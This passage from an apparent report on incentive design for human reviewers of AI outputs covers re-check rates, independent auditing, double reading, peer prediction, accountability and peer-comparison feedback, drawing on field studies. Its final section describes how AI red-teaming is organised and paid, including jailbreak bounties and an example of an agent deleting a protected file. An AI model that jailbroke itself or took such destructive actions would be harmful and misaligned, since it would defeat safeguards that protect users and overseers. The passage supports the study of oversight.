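Re-checking 20% of the riskiest 10% of outputs takes as much work as re-checking 2% of all outputs. It deters skipping much better because 1.6% of the outputs in that group are wrong. But it gives reviewers no reason to read the other outputs. Some re-checks should also come from the rest of the queue, to find errors in outputs with low risk scores.

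Re-checking the reasoning means asking how the reviewer reached a decision, which can reveal that they didn't read an output even when the output was correct. For example, a reviewer might note which passage in the source supports an AI summary's main claim. The figure in the table is based on the assumption that the second reader recognises half of the decisions made without reading. This method is also fairer to reviewers who read the output but missed the error, because they can still show that they read it.

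Notes take time, though, and reviewers can have a chatbot write them. At 30 seconds each, notes on 200 outputs would take 100 minutes a day. The employer could instead close the document after 2% of approvals and immediately ask the reviewer a question about it. A reviewer who reads 60 outputs a day would get about one question. This idea is untested. Easy questions would reward skimming, so the questions should concern the places where serious errors tend to occur.

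### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best field evidence on re-checks comes from environmental auditing in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, Gujarat had required factories with high pollution potential to hire an auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Control factories in the study later reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480), although an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At the lower price, many auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

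Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system on 473 factories over two years. They randomly selected about half the factories for a package of changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
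- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for suspended particles, a form of air pollution. When the engineers measured the same factories, 59% were over the limit. Auditors had placed 73% of their readings just under the limit, where a false figure would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

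The new system cut those false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firms reported more violations under the new one, so the improvement didn't come merely from attracting more honest auditors. Some cheating continued. Under the new system, 39% of the auditors' particle readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings.

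The factories responded by cutting pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest ones cleaned up. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few control factories with extremely high readings, and it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap those readings.

Since the factories got the whole package, the experiment can't show which part mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. A factory could bribe a well-paid auditor to lie if nobody re-checked the audits, and auditors known for leniency would still get more customers without random assignment. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, which is some separate evidence for that part, but the comparison was not randomised.

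Re-checks could catch false reports much more easily in Gujarat than they would in AI review. About 44% of readings in the comparison group were actually over the limit. At a 20% re-check rate, an auditor in the new system who made up a compliant figure therefore had roughly a 1 in 11 chance of contradicting a repeated measurement, compared with 1 in 25,000 for a reviewer in the imaginary team who skipped an output. The engineers could also measure the right answer with an instrument. The experiment is strong evidence for random assignment, independent pay and re-checks used together, but an employer can't copy the 20% rate and expect the same result when errors are rare.

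### Callers, hospitals and accountants

Daniel Nagin, James Rebitzer and colleagues studied re-checks at a telephone fund-raising company in *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (2002). Callers earned more if more people agreed to give, so they had a reason to report false pledges. The company rang some of the supposed donors to check. In the experiment, it varied how many of the false pledges it told callers about, which made the monitoring seem stricter or looser, while still measuring the real amount of cheating. Neither the callers nor their supervisors knew about the experiment.

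Many callers cheated more when the risk seemed lower, as the inspection formula predicts. But a substantial share didn't respond to the change, so an employer who sets re-checks for the least honest reviewer will be monitoring many people who don't need it. The callers who took advantage of looser monitoring tended to think worse of how the company treated them. The researchers didn't assign those opinions at random, so the study can't show that better treatment would have made the callers honest.

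Higher pay can also discourage dishonesty, because a reviewer with a good job has more to lose if caught, but this works only if decisions are re-checked. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, in which Di Tella and Schargrodsky found that higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

Accounting is a useful comparison because serious failures are rarer there and inspectors examine how the auditor worked. In the United States, inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) read the working papers of firms that audit listed companies to see whether the evidence the auditors gathered supports their conclusions. Some foreign governments refused for years to let the inspectors in, so Phillip Lamoreaux could compare auditors of US-listed companies who faced inspection with those who didn't. In *Does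 PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), he found that auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might not survive and reported more serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings.

Auditors may issue more warnings because they are taking more care, or just because they want to protect themselves. The difference in manipulated earnings makes pure self-protection less likely, although researchers can only estimate manipulation indirectly. Countries that admit inspectors may also differ in other ways from those that don't. Still, the result suggests that the prospect of having to produce good working papers can change what auditors do, even when few audits are found to be seriously wrong.

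### Two reviewers who can't see each other's answers

No instrument can measure whether an AI's summary is misleading. When the right answer is uncertain, the employer can have two people judge the same output separately and send disagreements to a third. Neither should see the other's decision, because it could influence them just as an AI's answer can.

Having two people check the work together may not reduce errors. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues compared two-person crews with people working alone in a simulated cockpit. The crews were just as likely to miss events that the automated aid failed to announce and to follow its wrong advice. Each person may have assumed that the other was checking, or both may have made the same mistake.

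Under the imaginary team's revised schedule, two people already read each output in the riskiest tenth. If one of them skips an output, there is about a 1 in 89 chance that it contains an error and the other reader catches it. That is a better chance than any re-check of outputs in the table gives, and the second reading is already part of the workload. If the two readers miss errors independently, there will be about ten or eleven disagreements a day across the whole team.

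Double reading also lets the employer estimate how many errors both people missed. Ecologists use the same method to count fish by catching some twice. If the first readers find 1,120 errors, the second readers find 1,120, and 784 are on both lists, the estimated total is

1,120 × 1,120 ÷ 784 = 1,600.

Together the readers found 1,456 different errors, so about 144 remain. This estimate is too low if some errors are hard for both readers to find. Suppose 400 of the 1,600 errors were too subtle for either reader to see, and each reader found 1,120 of the other 1,200. The formula would then give about 1,200, because errors that neither reader can find don't affect either list. An outside expert has to examine some outputs that both readers approved to find out how serious this problem is.

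### Peer prediction

Simple agreement between reviewers is a bad basis for pay, even though it would be cheaper because no third person has to be asked. If the imaginary team's reviewers all approve everything unread, they agree 100% of the time and would earn more than two careful reviewers, who agree on about 98% of outputs.

Peer prediction tries to fix this by paying people only when their answers help predict a colleague's. In a version that Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed in 2013, reviewers gain when they agree about the same output and lose when their answers to different outputs match. If they approve everything, the gains and losses cancel out.

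Suppose half the outputs in a batch are wrong, and a careful reviewer catches 70% of errors and wrongly rejects 1% of correct outputs. Two reviewers each earn $1 when they give the same answer on an output they both checked, but each lose $1 when one reviewer's answer on one output matches the other's answer on a different output.

| What the two reviewers do | Agree about the same output | Give the same answer to different outputs | Average pay each |
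|---|---|---|---|
| Both read carefully | 78% | 54% | 24 cents |
| Both approve everything | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| One reads, the other approves everything | 65% | 65% | 0 |
| Both reject outputs without a citation | 100% | 50% | 50 cents |

A reviewer earns more by reading carefully than by approving everything, provided the colleague reads carefully too. A reviewer who suspects that the colleague is approving everything gains nothing by reading alone. The last row shows a bigger problem. It assumes that half the outputs lack a citation and that missing citations are unrelated to errors. Two reviewers who judge outputs only by whether they have a citation earn more than twice as much as two who read carefully, because they never disagree.

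Reviewers wouldn't need to conspire to make the same mistakes, because people who do the same job tend to find the same shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues describe research in which experienced developers assumed that an AI agent's code was correct if it passed its tests. Reviewers who all use that rule will agree with each other, even when the code has faults that the tests don't cover. Reviewers who ask the same chatbot would agree even more closely.

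Alice Gao, James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown proved in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) that peer prediction cannot avoid this problem whenever people can coordinate on a signal that takes little effort to get. They also considered a simpler scheme, which compares a random share of answers with a trusted expert's and pays a flat amount for the rest. It gave stronger guarantees of honest effort than a large group of peer-prediction schemes and needed fewer expert answers.

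Rare errors cause trouble here too. If reviewers catch a share H of errors and have a false-alarm rate F, the average payment per $1 at stake is

2p(1 − p)(H − F)²,

where p is the share of outputs that are wrong. At the imaginary team's 0.2%, careful reading earns about a fifth of a cent for each dollar at stake. The employer would have to put about $168 at stake on every output to cover 32 cents of effort. Peer prediction therefore suits batches with many errors and matters of judgement, with experts checking a random part of the batch. It is a poor way to pay for watching a reliable AI.

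### Who gains from approval

Re-checks do little good if the people doing them want the same answer as the people they are checking. In the Gujarat experiment, the auditors no longer depended on the factory for their next job. A reviewer on an AI project may depend on the project in less obvious ways. For example, if the team's bonus depends on releasing a product by June, each serious error found in May costs the reviewer and their colleagues money.

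Financial ratings show how such interests can influence judgement. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies published in 2011. In one, a credit rating agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than the team responsible for winning business. The other compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake. This pattern is what one would expect if people go easy on those who pay them, though neither study was an experiment.

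The employer should pay AI reviewers from a budget that the product team doesn't control, and a manager outside that team should decide their promotions. Software should assign outputs at random among qualified reviewers. On many software teams, the author of a change picks its reviewer, so people with a deadline can choose the colleague who rarely objects. The funding of outside testers raises the same concern. If the person who directs an agent also approves its actions, a second person should approve any that would be hard to undo.

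Reviewers also need to be able to object without damaging their careers. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied large corporate frauds in the United States in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Of the named employees who exposed a fraud, 82% said that they had lost their job, left under pressure or seen their duties change significantly as a result. Reporting a faulty AI output is usually much less dramatic, but a reviewer who expects even a milder form of this treatment will wait for stronger evidence before objecting.

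Whoever decides on objections should record each one and explain any decision to overrule it. After six months, the employer can check whether its rule against retaliation is working by looking at whether people who often objected got worse assignments or evaluations than others with similar records.

Reviewers should also be able to report their own mistakes, but fines discourage this. If 2% of decisions are re-checked and getting caught costs $8,000, the expected fine for a wrong approval is $160, so a reviewer who thinks only about money will report one only if doing so costs less than that. The simplest solution is to charge nothing for a prompt correction. Similarly, the US Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for pilots who accidentally break a rule and report it within ten days to a confidential system that NASA runs.

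### Checking the second checker

Re-checking is even duller than the original review, because after the careful reviewer has removed 70% of the errors, only about 1 in 1,650 approved outputs is wrong. A second reader who knows that a colleague has approved everything in the queue will be tempted to agree, and agreeing will nearly always be correct.

The second reader's queue should look like an ordinary queue, with the first reviewer's decision hidden. Besides approved outputs, it should include some that the first reviewer rejected and some with planted errors. This makes errors more common in the queue and lets the employer measure the second reader's detection rate and false alarms. Adding a third reader to every re-check would not help, because that person would have the same problem as the second.

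For the imaginary team, re-checking 2% of approvals from the random sample means about eight outputs a day. The employer could add two planted errors and two rejected outputs, for a total of twelve, which would take 48 minutes at four minutes each. Over 50 working days, the planted errors would provide 100 tests, enough for a first indication of how well the second readers perform as a group. An expert from another part of the organisation could also examine a few of their decisions each month.

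The expert should have little to gain from either answer. In Gujarat, the engineers who repeated the measurements worked for colleges that never audited the factories in the study. They had experience taking the measurements but didn't compete for the auditors' customers. An AI company could use reviewers from a different product, who know how to judge an output but don't have to work with the people whose decisions they overturn.

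The chain of re-checks has to end somewhere, and it can reasonably end when the remaining checks are few enough for a senior person to do carefully. Customer complaints and incidents will occasionally test that person's judgement too, by revealing errors that everyone approved. The employer should trace each of these errors back through everyone who passed it, because if it blames only the first reviewer, the others will learn that agreeing is safe.

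### Having to explain a decision

A re-check may change behaviour even without a penalty, because people often think harder when they expect to explain themselves. In the 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick described earlier, students made fewer errors when they were accountable for overall performance or accuracy, but accountability for other parts of the task didn't help as much. Reviewers who have to explain a slow week but never a bad approval are accountable for speed, which may not make them more accurate.

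In the 1999 flight experiment, students often followed the aid's wrong advice even though they underestimated its reliability. Skitka reports in *Automation* that they thought its directions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Telling them the aid was less reliable than they thought would have been false. They already had enough doubt to justify checking the instruments, but they needed an incentive to do it.

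Professional pilots didn't respond in the same way. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making some pilots accountable in simulated flights had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whichever group they were in, checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The researchers noticed this only afterwards, and more careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Professionals may also already expect to answer for their decisions, in which case an experimenter's request would add little.

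*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a simulated combat task in which 52 students had an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors unless they were held accountable. This result is a poor guide to an AI that is wrong once in 500 outputs, because anyone who checked the students' aid would soon find a mistake. Wilkins also cautions in a thesis that little accountability research has examined people working with automation.

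Just telling people they are responsible is weaker still. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes research on an AI hiring tool in which reminding users that the final decision was theirs didn't help. The reminder didn't mean anyone would ask them about that decision.

In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability improves thinking only under fairly specific conditions. Before making up their minds, people have to know that they will be held accountable. The person they answer to should be well informed, care about accuracy and have a legitimate reason to ask, and they shouldn't know which answer that person wants. Asking how they reached the decision also works better than judging them by how it turned out. A manager who obviously wants the product released doesn't meet most of these conditions, so reviewers will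 prepare arguments for approval instead of looking for errors.

A weekly meeting could satisfy these conditions. Each reviewer would explain two decisions that somebody else picked at random, including approvals that turned out to be right. The questioner should read the outputs first but not say in advance what they think of them. With 20 reviewers and five minutes per decision, this takes a little over three hours of the questioner's time a week, and ten minutes of each reviewer's if they attend one at a time.

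### What control does to goodwill

Re-checking decisions could make reviewers feel distrusted, and people who feel distrusted may do only what they have to. Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested this in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). One participant, the agent, received 120 points and chose how many to give to another, the principal, who got two points for each one given. Before the agent chose, the principal could either require at least 10 points or leave the choice open. Agents gave about 23 points on average when the principal left the choice open and 17.5 when the principal set the minimum. The minimum stopped the most selfish agents from giving nothing, but others gave less because they took it as a sign of distrust.

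The finding is famous but not very secure. In 2012, Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner published four repetitions of the experiment, with 476 people. They mostly found small hidden costs, and principals who used control generally earned more than those who didn't. The game also differs from employment, since the agents had no job description and were giving away their own points, while a reviewer already expects an employer to care whether the work gets done.

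How an employer imposes control seems to matter. *Hidden Costs of Control Under Aligned Monetary Incentives* describes an experiment in which control did less damage when a rule set in advance applied it to everyone than when somebody imposed it on a particular person, but the people in charge were less willing to use the general rule. Judd Kessler and Stephen Leider found in 2012 that a minimum requirement often did no harm if both sides had agreed to it. These experiments support random re-checks that everyone knows about from the start. An employer who starts re-checking one reviewer after an argument is likely to get a worse reaction, even if the number of re-checks is the same.

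Monitoring can also cause problems in parts of the job that nobody monitors. *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring* reports a field experiment in which researchers hired students to identify euro coins. Checking the students' work improved its quality only when mistakes carried harsh penalties, but it made the students substantially less punctual whether or not the penalties were harsh. About 10% of the students stole coins, and checking their work had no effect on theft. The students worked only briefly, so they had less reason than permanent employees to protect their reputation.

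An employer who introduces re-checks should therefore watch for changes in the parts of the job they don't cover. Reviewers might stop helping new colleagues, write poorer explanations of errors, or no longer mention problems outside their assigned outputs. It would help to start with a randomly chosen half of the team and compare the two halves after three months. With ten reviewers in each half, only a large difference would stand out, but the employer might notice a loss of goodwill before extending the re-checks to everyone.

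## Showing reviewers how they compare with their colleagues

Planted errors and re-checks give the employer a score for each reviewer, and the cheapest way to use it is to tell the reviewer. But a reviewer who hears that they caught 78 of 100 planted errors can't tell whether that is good. It looks poor if the best reviewers catch 90 and excellent if they catch 75.

Telling reviewers how they compare with their colleagues gives them a norm as well as feedback, because they learn what others in the same job achieve. If colleagues can see the scores too, a reviewer's reputation is also at stake. A prize for the best score makes reviewers rivals, because one gains when another does badly. An employer can supply only the norm by sending each reviewer the comparison privately, with no prize.

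### Private emails about antibiotics

Daniella Meeker and colleagues tested private comparison in a trial published in JAMA in 2016. They studied antibiotic prescribing by 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles, for respiratory infections that antibiotics don't help. They randomly assigned each practice to one or more of three measures, or to none, for 18 months. The first measure displayed suggestions for other treatments in the electronic record. The second required clinicians who prescribed an antibiotic to type a justification into the patient's record. The third was a monthly email that compared the clinician with the best performers.

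*Clinician Job Satisfaction After Peer Comparison Feedback* (Doctor, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) describes the emails, which labelled clinicians in the best tenth of their region "top performer" and the rest "not a top performer". Ties counted, so any number of clinicians could be top performers. Everyone saw their own rate, and those outside the top group also saw the top performers' rate.

The table shows the share of visits for these infections that ended with an antibiotic prescription.

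| | Start | Month 18 | Extra fall, compared with no measure | A year after the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 24.1% | 13.1% | | 11.8% |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 points | 8.8% |
| Written justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 points | 10.2% |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 points | 6.3% |

The effect of suggested alternatives could have been chance, but the effects of the other two measures were statistically significant. Clinicians with none of the measures also cut their rate of inappropriate prescribing by 11 percentage points, so about two-thirds of the fall under peer comparison would probably have happened anyway. They had all been taught the guidelines and had agreed to take part in a study. *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* reports a small pilot of the same three measures. The rate fell from 24.7% to 5.2%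 in a year, and none of the measures had a detectable effect.

CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* reports that the rate rose in all three groups after the measures stopped, but only the peer-comparison group's rate stayed significantly below that of clinicians who had received no measure. The researchers suggest that careful prescribing may have become part of these clinicians' professional self-image. They also point out that clinicians could quickly notice when the prompts in the electronic record disappeared. An outside specialist quoted by CIDRAP partly credited "public shaming", but that explanation doesn't fit well with comparisons sent by private email.

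The trial compared the emails with no individual feedback, so it can't show how much of the effect came from the peer comparison. The NHS's *Effect of Antibiotic-Prescribing Feedback to High-Volume Primary Care Physicians* summarises a Canadian trial with the same limitation. A single letter with peer comparison, sent to some of 3,465 high prescribers, cut prescribing by 5% relative to no letter.

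Cochrane's *Audit and feedback*, a 2026 review of 292 randomised trials in health care, found that feedback raised the share of cases in which professionals did what they should by a median of 2.7 percentage points and an average of 6.2. Trials that directly tested feedback with and without peer comparison favoured including it. Effects were larger when people were compared with top performers or a benchmark, and when feedback measured individuals instead of teams. Comparing people with the average made no significant difference.

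Comparing people with the average may fail because half of them learn that they are already doing better than they need to. In a 2007 study by Wesley Schultz and colleagues, Californian households that used less electricity than their neighbours increased their use after learning this, unless the message also included a sign of approval.

The Cochrane findings about design come mostly from comparisons between trials, so other differences between the trials could explain them. Results also vary widely. Xu, Brown and colleagues combined 56 trials in *Audit and Feedback Interventions for Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care* and found 23% fewer unnecessary antibiotic courses with feedback. But nearly all the variation in some of their results reflected real differences between trials rather than chance.

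### A public list of the top 25 doctors

Reiff, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *When peer comparison information harms physician well-being*, studied 199 primary care doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, for five months. Every doctor received a monthly email showing the share of recommended preventive care that their patients had completed. At randomly chosen clinics, the email also named the "Top 25 Primary Care Physicians" and told the recipient where they stood. At a third group of clinics, doctors got the same comparison and their local leaders received training in how to support them.

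| | Own score only | With comparison | With comparison and trained leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended care ordered within a week of a visit | 9.4% | 10.5% | 9.9% |
| Job satisfaction, out of 7 | 5.47 | 4.95 | 5.29 |
| Burnout, out of 5 | 1.93 | 2.47 | 2.09 |
| Feeling supported by leaders, out of 5 | 3.52 | 3.02 | 3.55 |
| Job satisfaction four months after the emails stopped | 5.22 | 4.64 | 5.21 |

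The comparison did not significantly improve the doctors' work, but it made them less satisfied and more burned out. Doctors with high scores seem to have disliked it as much as those with low ones. In a survey a year later, 68% of the doctors who had received the comparison but whose leaders had not been trained said they never wanted the emails to resume. Some doctors called the ranking inappropriate, and others objected that a single number could not represent the quality of their care.

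The leaders' training consisted of two four-hour workshops, followed by emails and individual meetings about problems at their clinics. A main aim was to help them explain why the health system used this score. Doctors under trained leaders were about as satisfied as those who saw only their own scores, but Reiff and colleagues can't tell which part of the training helped. They also hadn't predicted the harm. The pandemic cut short their planned year-long trial, and doctors might have got used to the comparison emails if it had run in full.

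Doctor and colleagues looked for the same harm among the clinicians in Meeker's trial and found none. Average job satisfaction was 0.11 points higher with peer comparison on a five-point scale, and the result ruled out a fall of 0.32 points or more. They list several differences from the Los Angeles trial that might explain this. Meeker's emails were private and concerned a decision that clinicians fully controlled, and every clinician could become a top performer. The Los Angeles score depended partly on whether patients turned up for their tests, and only 25 doctors could make the list. Because the trials differed in all these ways at once, they don't show which difference matters most.

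*Reconsidering performance management to support innovative changes in health care services* observes that studies of clinical feedback almost never report harmful side effects, unlike studies of financial incentives. But the feedback studies may have missed such effects. Reiff and colleagues note that earlier research on peer comparison mostly measured the behaviour the comparison was meant to change.

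### What a reviewer can do about a low score

Peer comparison suits prescribing unusually well. Doctors have guidelines on when an antibiotic is useless, medical records show how often each doctor prescribes one, and a doctor who wants a better rate can simply stop. Reviewers are harder to compare because their misses mostly go unseen, and the figures an employer can easily see are the wrong ones to use. Reviewers who learn that colleagues check 30% more outputs a day will hurry, and those who learn that colleagues reject twice as many can match them by rejecting more outputs at random.

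Planted errors make it possible to compare reviewers' detection rates, but reviewers can't decide to catch more errors the way doctors can decide to write fewer prescriptions. A low score may prompt someone who has been skipping outputs to read them, but someone who already reads everything needs to know which errors they are missing. In the Cochrane review, feedback worked better when it came with a specific plan for improvement and involved a local colleague the recipient already knew.

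The message should also include the false-alarm rate. If reviewers compare themselves only on catches, the reviewer who objects to everything will set the norm.

### Twenty equal reviewers in a league table

Suppose all 20 members of the imaginary team truly catch 80% of planted errors, and the employer scores each of them on 100 such errors. Luck typically moves a score by 4 percentage points (the standard error). The usual 95% margin is twice that, so the team's scores will probably range from about 72% to 88%. Few managers seeing those scores would guess that the people at the top and bottom were equally good.

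At four planted errors a day for each reviewer, the employer could publish a table every 25 working days, praising the top five reviewers and warning the bottom five. After a year and ten tables, about 19 of the 20 reviewers would have been warned at least once and about 19 praised at least once, even if all 20 did equally good work. The bottom five in any table would catch about 75% of the planted errors on average and the top five about 85%, but both groups would average about 80% in the next table because their luck would not last. The manager might wrongly conclude that warnings work and praise makes people lazy.

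Real reviewers do differ. If their true rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the reliability of the scores (the part of their variation that isn't luck) is

5² ÷ (5² + 4²) = 0.61.

With 400 tests each, the standard error halves to 2 points and reliability rises to 0.86. On 100 tests, a reviewer who truly catches 84% has about a 26% chance of scoring no higher than a colleague who truly catches 80%. On 400 tests, that chance falls to about 8%.

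The employer can also shrink each score towards the team's average:

adjusted score = average + reliability × (score − average).

On 100 tests, shrinking moves a score of 72% to about 75% and a score of 88% to about 85%. If the reviewers were all equally good, reliability would be zero and everyone's adjusted score would be 80%. When everyone has taken the same number of tests, shrinking doesn't change the order, so it can't make a ranking more accurate, but it does make the gaps between scores more realistic. It also prevents people with few tests from dominating the list. A part-time reviewer who catches 18 of 20 planted errors has a raw score of 90% and an adjusted score of about 82%, while a colleague who scores 88% on 400 tests has an adjusted score of about 87%.

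The employer could look more closely at the work of any reviewer who scores more than three standard errors below the average. On 100 tests that limit is 68%, and if all the reviewers on a team are equally good, there is only about a 3% chance that any of them falls below it. But a reviewer whose true catch rate is 70% would fall below it less than a third of the time. On 400 tests the limit rises to 74%, and the same reviewer would fall below it about 95% of the time.

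Luck also makes the best performers look better than they are. In the team of equals, the top two scores on 100 tests each would average between 86% and 87%. In a message modelled on Meeker's, the other 18 people would then see a standard about 6 points above anyone's true catch rate. With 1,000 tests each, the gap would shrink to about 2 points.

### Rankings, prizes and team targets

Public rankings make people's reputations depend on this luck. They can also discourage those with the most room to improve. In the Los Angeles trial, the doctors with the lowest scores were the most likely to feel incapable of changing.

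A prize for the best score gives some people a reason to try harder. In the team of equals, a reviewer who improved from 80% to 84% would raise their chance of winning from 5% to more than 20%. But one who improved from 70% to 74% would still win less than 1% of the time, so a prize gives the least incentive to the reviewers the employer most needs to change.

Competitors can also win by making their colleagues do worse. Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015), in *Sabotage in Contests*, define sabotage as a deliberate and costly act that damages a rival's chance of winning. A reviewer could do this by not mentioning a new kind of error that the AI has started to make, or by ruling against a colleague's objection. Employers can rarely observe sabotage, so economists study it mainly in laboratories. Jeffrey Carpenter, Peter Matthews and John Schirm had students prepare letters and addressed envelopes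 and then judge each other's output. When the students competed for a prize, they marked their rivals down, and they worked less because they expected their rivals to mark them down too.

In *Incentives in Tournaments with Endogenous Prize Selection*, Harbring and Irlenbusch (2005) ran a contest in which workers dealt repeatedly with the same employer. They found that competition was not the only influence on the workers' behaviour. Good relations might therefore limit sabotage, but it is safer not to let competing reviewers judge each other's objections.

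Reviewers paid by rank could also agree not to compete and settle on a comfortable level of effort. Oriana Bandiera, Iwan Barankay and Imran Rasul found similar behaviour on a British fruit farm where the pay per kilo fell as the pickers' average output rose, so each person's hard work cost the others money. Productivity rose by at least 50% when the farm switched to a fixed rate per kilo. Under the old scheme, pickers had held back more when they worked beside friends, but only where they could see each other work.

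The Gujarat pollution auditors also earned more if they ranked higher, and they reported more honestly. But they worked for separate firms, and independent engineers repeated their measurements, so they could do little to damage a rival's score. Reviewers who share an office and a chat channel are much more like the workers on the fruit farm.

Team targets remove the motive for sabotage and encourage people to share what they know about the AI's mistakes. But they give each person little reason to work harder, because 19 colleagues share the benefit. In a later experiment on the same farm, Bandiera and colleagues found that publishing a ranking of teams lowered average productivity by about 14%, while adding a cash prize raised it by about 24%. A prize would probably help less and cause more arguments among reviewers, because careful reading is harder to measure than the weight of picked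 fruit. A team's score is still useful as information, especially if it shows which kinds of error everyone tends to miss.

### When agreement punishes the person who is right

Employers without planted errors often compare reviewers by how often each one agrees with colleagues. A Guardian investigation by Varsha Bansal, reproduced in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025), describes how this worked for people who rated the output of Google's AI through the contractor GlobalLogic. Several raters judged the same case, and those who disagreed met to reach consensus. One rater said that in practice "the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their answers". This is a single worker's account, but Casilli, a sociologist who studies such workers, likewise told the newspaper that people with more cultural capital or motivation may sway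 the group.

Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s showed that this pressure can be strong even without bullying. People judged which of three lines matched another, a task they almost never got wrong alone. When everyone else in the room had deliberately given the same wrong answer, they repeated it about a third of the time. Most of the effect disappeared when one other person gave the right answer.

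Even without social pressure, agreement is a poor measure of skill when errors are hard to find. If a reviewer catches a share h of a certain kind of error and colleagues catch a share q of it, the reviewer agrees with a colleague about a wrong output with probability

hq + (1 − h)(1 − q).

Reviewers who are better at noticing an error agree with their colleagues more often only if those colleagues notice it more than half the time. Suppose the AI sometimes leaves an important warning out of a summary, and most reviewers notice only 20% of the time. They agree with each other on 68% of these summaries, but a reviewer who notices 90% of the time agrees with them on only 26%. This reviewer's agreement rate is lowest on the errors that the team most needs help to find.

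Two people separately read each of the imaginary team's riskiest outputs. If each catches 70% of the 1,600 errors and they miss errors independently, 672 errors will be caught by only one of them. Approving an output whenever they disagree would let those 672 errors through, so lone objections are far too valuable to overrule automatically, even though only about a quarter of them would be right.

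Reviewers can also disagree for good reasons. Korn and Welty (2026) point out in *Building better AI benchmarks* that people approach problems from different perspectives and often disagree, and that researchers have seldom studied the effect of ignoring this. A low agreement rate might mean that a reviewer is careless, that the written standard is vague, or that the reviewer knows something the others don't.

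When reviewers disagree, an employer should send the case to an expert who doesn't know who made which decision, and leave the disagreement out of the reviewers' personal scores. A reviewer whose lone objections often turn out to be right deserves credit for them and could teach colleagues what to look for.

### A private comparison with a standard everyone can reach

The medical trials give the best support to a private message about the individual's own work, with a demanding standard and practical advice. The employer could set the standard at what its best reviewers have sustained over a year, after shrinking their scores, and let any number of people reach it. A message might read as follows:

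"You caught 78% of 250 planted errors this year, give or take 5 points, and wrongly rejected 1% of correct outputs. Our standard is 85%. You most often missed summaries that left out a warning."

The revised schedule's random sample includes one planted error a day, so collecting 250 tests takes a year. Reviewers would still hear about each planted error immediately, and only the comparison with colleagues would be delayed. The delay may not matter much, because the Cochrane review unexpectedly found smaller effects in trials that repeated their feedback.

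An experienced reviewer whom the recipient respects should deliver the message in person, explain why the employer uses this score, and go through a few of the missed errors. They should also discuss anything that makes careful work difficult, such as a vague standard or too many outputs. No money should depend on how a reviewer compares with colleagues. The employer should survey job satisfaction before and after the first round, because the harm from ranking the Los Angeles doctors did not show up in their performance figures.

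## How AI developers and outside testers organise red-teaming and evaluation

Red-teamers choose where to look for failures instead of working through a queue as reviewers do, and this makes red-teamers' effort easier to reward. A tester who gets an agent to delete a protected file can usually repeat the failure in front of a witness, but a reviewer who approves a correct output has no evidence of having read it.

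### Who tests AI systems and what they earn

Published pay figures are scattered, and many are several years old. Job adverts give salaries for staff at developers and government institutes. In 2023 the Financial Times interviewed experts who had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release. Anthropic described its crowd workers in a 2022 paper, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, and has announced some of its bounties. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, a November 2026 post by the non-profit research lab Transluce, describes the most recent arrangement.

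| Testers | Pay | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's alignment researchers (2025 adverts) | More than $300,000 a year, plus equity | Salaried |
| UK AI Security Institute's technical staff (2025 adverts) | £65,000 to £145,000 a year | Salaried |
| About 50 outside experts on GPT-4 | About $100 an hour | 10 to 40 hours each |
| 324 crowd workers for Anthropic | $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations, or $20 an hour | Half an hour or less for five conversations |
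| Bounty hunters for Anthropic (2024–25) | Up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak | More than 3,000 hours among 183 people |
| Transluce's staff at OpenAI | Nothing from OpenAI | Six weeks |

A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets past a model's safeguards on a whole set of forbidden questions.

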